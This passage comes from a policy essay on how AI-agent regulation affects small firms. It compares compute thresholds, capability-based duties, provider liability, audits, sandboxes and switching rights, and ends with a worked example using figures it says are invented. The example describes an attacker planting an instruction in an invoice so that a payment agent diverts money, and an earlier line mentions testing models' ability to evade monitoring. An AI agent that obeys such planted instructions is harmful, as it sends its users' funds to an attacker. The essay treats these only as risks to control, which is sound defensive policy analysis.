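Lowering the threshold risks covering smaller firms. The EU already presumes that models above $10^{25}$ operations pose a systemic risk, though developers can challenge this. An American bill drafted by Anthropic used the same number, and the investor David Sacks warned that it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Even the higher threshold of $10^{26}$ will cover more developers over time. The Center for Data Innovation cites projections that about 30 notable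 models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of these will be far from the frontier, while the threshold still misses some of the strongest models.

The alternative is to test what a finished model can do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models scored almost the same on the main measure of initial training but rose from 130 to 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Gains of this kind come from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Anthropic proposes evaluating models' final capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring and their part in developing new AI, with independent evaluators inside the laboratories. Anthropic's own models would still be subject to the rules, so the proposal is not an obvious attempt to escape them. But evaluations are a fixed cost, and a company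 with Anthropic's revenue can pay for them more easily than a new developer can.

Regulators could limit that cost by using computing power as a first filter and capability tests as a complement, with exemptions and tiers, as LawAI, a legal research group, recommends. A small developer far below the computing threshold would then never need the expensive tests, unless it had derived its model from a much stronger one. Somebody also has to keep the threshold up to date. California's legislature removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition and left a state department to recommend changes. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of which companies to cover as one that will shape California's approach for years. In November the state announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading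 AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), so a definition written for transparency rules may soon determine which companies have to meet costlier duties.

None of these definitions is much of a guide to the harm an individual agent can do, because a model trained with a thousandth of the threshold can still empty a bank account if someone gives it the password.

### Duties that depend on what the agent can do

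A rule can instead set duties by the agent's permissions. For a payment agent, the largest loss before anyone stops it is roughly

$$E = L \times r \times t$$

where $L$ is the most it can pay at once, $r$ is the number of payments per hour and $t$ is the number of hours until somebody notices. An agent that can pay €200 at a time, 60 times an hour, could lose €60,000 in five hours. If the payment system also refuses to pay out more than €5,000 a day, the loss is at most €5,000. The rule could require human approval and detailed logs for the first agent and only the cap and a simple log for the second.

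Firms would also cluster below a threshold of this kind. But a firm that limits its agent to €5,000 a day to avoid a rule reduces the damage the agent can do, unlike a firm that stops at 49 employees, which makes nobody safer.

European payment law already works partly this way. Under technical rules the EU adopted in 2017, a customer can make an online payment of up to €30 without a second check, such as a code sent to a phone. The customer must pass the check again after five such payments in a row or a total of €100, depending on which limit the payment company uses. A payment company with little fraud may skip the check on larger sums, up to €100 for card payments if its fraud rate is no higher than 0.13%, and up to €500 if it is no higher than 0.01%. A new shop doesn't need its own fraud record, because the rules use the payment company's rate. These rules show that regulators can write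 and enforce duties based on capability, but not how such duties affect the entry of new firms, which nobody seems to have measured for agents.

Permissions are also harder to classify than the formula suggests, because two that are harmless separately, such as reading a database and sending email, can be dangerous together. An attacker could also split one large payment into many small ones, which the limit of five payments is meant to prevent. A capability-based rule therefore has to cover combinations of permissions and running totals as well as single actions. Each addition makes the rule more accurate but harder for a ten-person firm to understand, so regulators would do better to publish a short list of common agent types and their duties than to leave every firm to work out its own class.

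### Moving duties to the model provider

Rules can also spare small firms by putting the duty on the company that supplies their AI model. If a provider spends €10 million a year on making its model more resistant to planted instructions, and 10,000 firms build agents on it, the cost is €1,000 per firm. No firm could achieve much alone with that sum. Regulating the provider also avoids a problem found in Laufer and colleagues' model, where a minimum safety standard that applies only to the firm building on the provider's technology can lead the provider to do less about safety.

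The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a choice between regulating models and regulating their uses. Rules on models concentrate the burden on developers and leave users freer to adopt AI, while rules on uses can be as onerous, and often more so. But a model provider doesn't know the limits a business sets, such as that a particular clerk may refund only €200. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that model developers cannot manage the risks alone and should not be expected to.

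Model providers, agent providers and deployers therefore have to divide the safety work. The model provider should handle whatever is the same in every use, such as making the model resist planted instructions and documenting its known failures. The agent provider and deployer have to set the limits that depend on the job. This division fails when a start-up downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, because the model provider can no longer monitor or update that copy. The start-up saves money on the model but has to do more of the safety work itself.

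A duty on model providers can also entrench them. If the law makes a provider responsible for everything built on its model, the provider has a reason, or an excuse, to refuse unknown customers. A narrower duty, with a published list of what the provider must supply, would make such refusals harder to justify.

### Shared tools, standards and certificates

The prices of runtime controls show that free software has already made the policy engine cheap, but small firms still lack an inexpensive way to know that they have done enough to comply. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows an official technical standard can presume that it meets the duties the standard covers, so it does not have to build its own case for compliance from scratch. According to the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, late standards have made the burden heavier than expected. Orrick explains that the Omnibus also requires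 the Commission to request standards that satisfy both the AI Act and existing product law, so that firms need not follow two sets.

Helping to draft a standard takes staff and months of meetings, which favours large companies. Public funding to help small firms take part would help, and so would a free reference implementation that shows one way to meet each requirement. ACT asked for templates and practical tools but says its members mostly got changes to legal text. If every firm uses the same tool, one flaw will expose them all. Open code makes such a flaw easier to find and repair, if somebody pays to maintain it.

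Firms would spend less on certification if countries accepted each other's audits. A start-up that needs a €50,000 audit in each of five countries would pay €250,000, but only €50,000 if all five accepted the first audit. The three American state laws contain a version of this idea. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes provisions that let developers meet certain state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. The laws also share their scope and core definitions, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. These provisions benefit large model developers first, but agent rules could copy them.

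When one certificate is accepted in many markets, firms will look for the most lenient auditor, much as New York drivers looked for lenient garages. Changing who chooses and pays the auditor can prevent this. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report an experiment with almost 500 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. For half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers randomly assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

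A central fund could also charge small firms less. But it would not create more auditors, and ACT warns that the EU has too few certifying bodies for the upcoming high-risk assessments. After Sarbanes-Oxley, the largest accounting firms dropped many of their smaller clients when they had more work than their staff could handle. If certifying bodies do the same, a start-up with a compliant agent could miss its launch while waiting for an assessment.

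### Test environments run by regulators

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a product under a regulator's supervision before meeting every requirement. The firm can learn early whether its agent is likely to comply, and it can show investors that a regulator has looked at the company.

The best evidence comes from the sandbox that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened for financial technology firms. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the regulatory sandbox*, found that firms raised 15% more capital after they entered than comparable firms did, and that their probability of raising any rose by 50%. Regulators pick promising applicants, which could make the sandbox look more effective than it is, so the researchers also compared firms admitted early with firms admitted later, and found similar results. They measured funding, not safety or market share, so their results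 support the claim that a sandbox helps firms get started but don't show what happens to the firms' customers.

The Omnibus creates an EU-level sandbox and gives small firms and small mid-caps priority. It also allows more testing in real conditions outside sandboxes, including for recruitment and credit scoring. ACT says access is promised but not guaranteed, since the entry requirements are not settled. Even a good sandbox holds few firms at a time, and those left out may find it harder to raise money once investors expect firms to have a place in it. Regulators can help firms outside the sandbox by publishing what they learn from each test, so that the next firm with a similar agent doesn't need a place.

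### Rights to switch and to connect

A rule can also help small firms by making customers easier to win. In Burnat and Davidson's model, vendors put more effort into preventing harm when switching costs are lower, so lowering those costs is one of the few measures that could improve both competition and safety. A right to switch agents would let a shop take its rules, logs and stored customer preferences to a new vendor in a usable format. A right to connect would let an outside agent use a phone or an office suite on the same terms as the platform owner's own agent.

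Phone number portability provides a natural experiment in making it easier to switch providers. Until 1993, an American business that changed its toll-free provider lost its number. Viard (2007), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?*, found that AT&T had charged higher margins on contracts with more toll-free service, and that this difference shrank as the right to keep the number approached. But easier switching doesn't always help small firms. Shi, Chiang and Rhee (2006) found that number portability increased concentration in Hong Kong's mobile phone market because customers switched to the larger networks. Given a right to switch AI agents, businesses worried about liability might likewise move to the best-known one.

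A right to connect deals more directly with the advantage of owning the phone or the office suite. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, point out that people reach AI through browsers, search engines and app stores, and argue that the failure to regulate those markets led to new levels of concentration. Open banking, which gave new lenders access to customer records, shows that requiring access can bring in new firms. The requirement would fall on the largest platforms, so it needs a size threshold, but no start-up is close enough to that threshold for it to discourage growth.

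Platform owners point out that every outside connection gives attackers another way in, but their own agents do too. A neutral body, of the kind the Open Markets Institute proposes, could apply the same published security tests to both.

### Can a small firm's agent do as much harm?

The harm an AI agent can do depends on its permissions and on how many people it acts for, and neither has much to do with the number of staff at the firm running it. Two people can put an agent in charge of thousands of bank accounts. Exemptions for small firms are based on the assumption that small firms do little damage. That assumption is less reliable for firms that run agents than for small factories, whose pollution is often limited by how much they produce.

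Small firms may also cause a large share of total losses. Suppose exempt firms handle 30% of all agent payments, and those payments are twice as likely to go wrong as payments at regulated firms. The exempt firms would then cause 46% of the losses. Small firms are less able to pay for such losses, so people harmed by their agents may recover less than people harmed by a large firm's agents.

This objection is decisive against exempting a firm from the controls themselves, but weaker against exempting it from some of the proof that those controls work. According to SEC figures that GAO reported, small US companies exempt from the auditor's test had to correct material accounting errors about as often as larger companies that were not exempt. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the exemption, and an accounting error differs from a stolen payment, but it suggests that a full independent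 audit adds less protection than one would expect for the price.

Insurance could cover damages that a small firm lacks the assets to pay. EU law already requires firms that start payments from customers' bank accounts to hold professional indemnity insurance or a comparable guarantee. Insurers have their own reasons to ask about spending limits and stop buttons, and their premiums rise with risk rather than the number of staff. A new firm without a track record would probably pay more at first, and insurers may refuse risks they can't estimate, so a public guarantee might be needed while the market develops.

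### A ten-person firm whose agent makes payments

This example uses invented figures to compare three rules. A firm with ten staff sells an agent that pays invoices for 200 small businesses. The agent makes 400,000 payments a year, averaging €250 each, through a licensed payment company. The firm has €1 million in revenue, a 20% profit margin before compliance costs, and €200,000 in assets.

The danger is that an attacker plants an instruction in an invoice that makes the agent send money to the attacker's account. The agent pays out €400,000 on an average working day, so if an attacker diverted every payment and nobody noticed for two working days, the loss would be €800,000.

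Under the uniform rule, every provider of a payment agent must have full documentation, a quality management system and a yearly independent audit, which together cost €200,000 a year. The provider must also rent and maintain runtime controls for €20,000 and have a person spend a minute on one payment in ten, which costs about €27,000 at €40 an hour. The controls cap payments to new or changed accounts at €200 per customer per day unless a person approves more.

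The size exemption frees every firm with less than €2 million in revenue from all of this, and the example assumes that an exempt firm does only what the law requires.

The capability-based rule applies to any agent that can pay new accounts, whatever the size of its provider. It requires the same controls and the same limit, but a person reviews only the 2% of payments that the controls flag, which costs about €5,000 a year. Public templates and occasional spot checks replace the full paperwork and audit, and cost €25,000 instead of €200,000.

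| | Uniform rule | Size exemption | Capability-based rule with shared tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly compliance cost | €247,000 | €0 | €50,000 |
| Yearly profit after that cost | Loss of €47,000 | €200,000 | €150,000 |
| Largest loss in a two-day attack | €80,000 | €800,000 | €80,000 |
| Part of that loss beyond the firm's assets | None | €600,000 | None |
| Effect on growth | The firm probably closes or never starts | A strong reason to stay below €2 million | No jump in cost at any size |

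The uniform rule protects customers well in theory, but this firm can't afford to comply, so its customers would go back to paying by hand or move to a larger provider. The firm does best under the exemption, but its customers could lose €600,000 that it couldn't repay.

The exemption also discourages growth. Once the firm passes €2 million in revenue, it must pay €220,000 a year in fixed costs, plus the cost of human reviews, which rises with the number of payments. Its revenue would have to reach almost €3.6 million before it made more profit than it did just below the threshold. A firm that expects to grow slowly may decide to stop growing, or sell itself to a company that already complies.

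The controls reduce the loss from an attack by €720,000. The capability-based rule is therefore worth its cost if, without the controls, such an attack has at least a 7% chance of succeeding in a given year. That chance would have to be about 34% for the uniform rule to be worth its cost, unless the full audit prevents other losses.

The comparison is most sensitive to the €25,000 for templates and spot checks. If they cost €120,000, the capability-based rule would cost €145,000 a year and leave the firm with €55,000 in profit, so it would survive but have much less to invest. The rule also takes a larger share of revenue from small firms. It takes 5% from this firm, and would take about 0.6% from a firm with €100 million in revenue and the same costs per payment. A regulator could narrow that gap by paying for the small firm's spot checks, without changing the limit on payments to new accounts.
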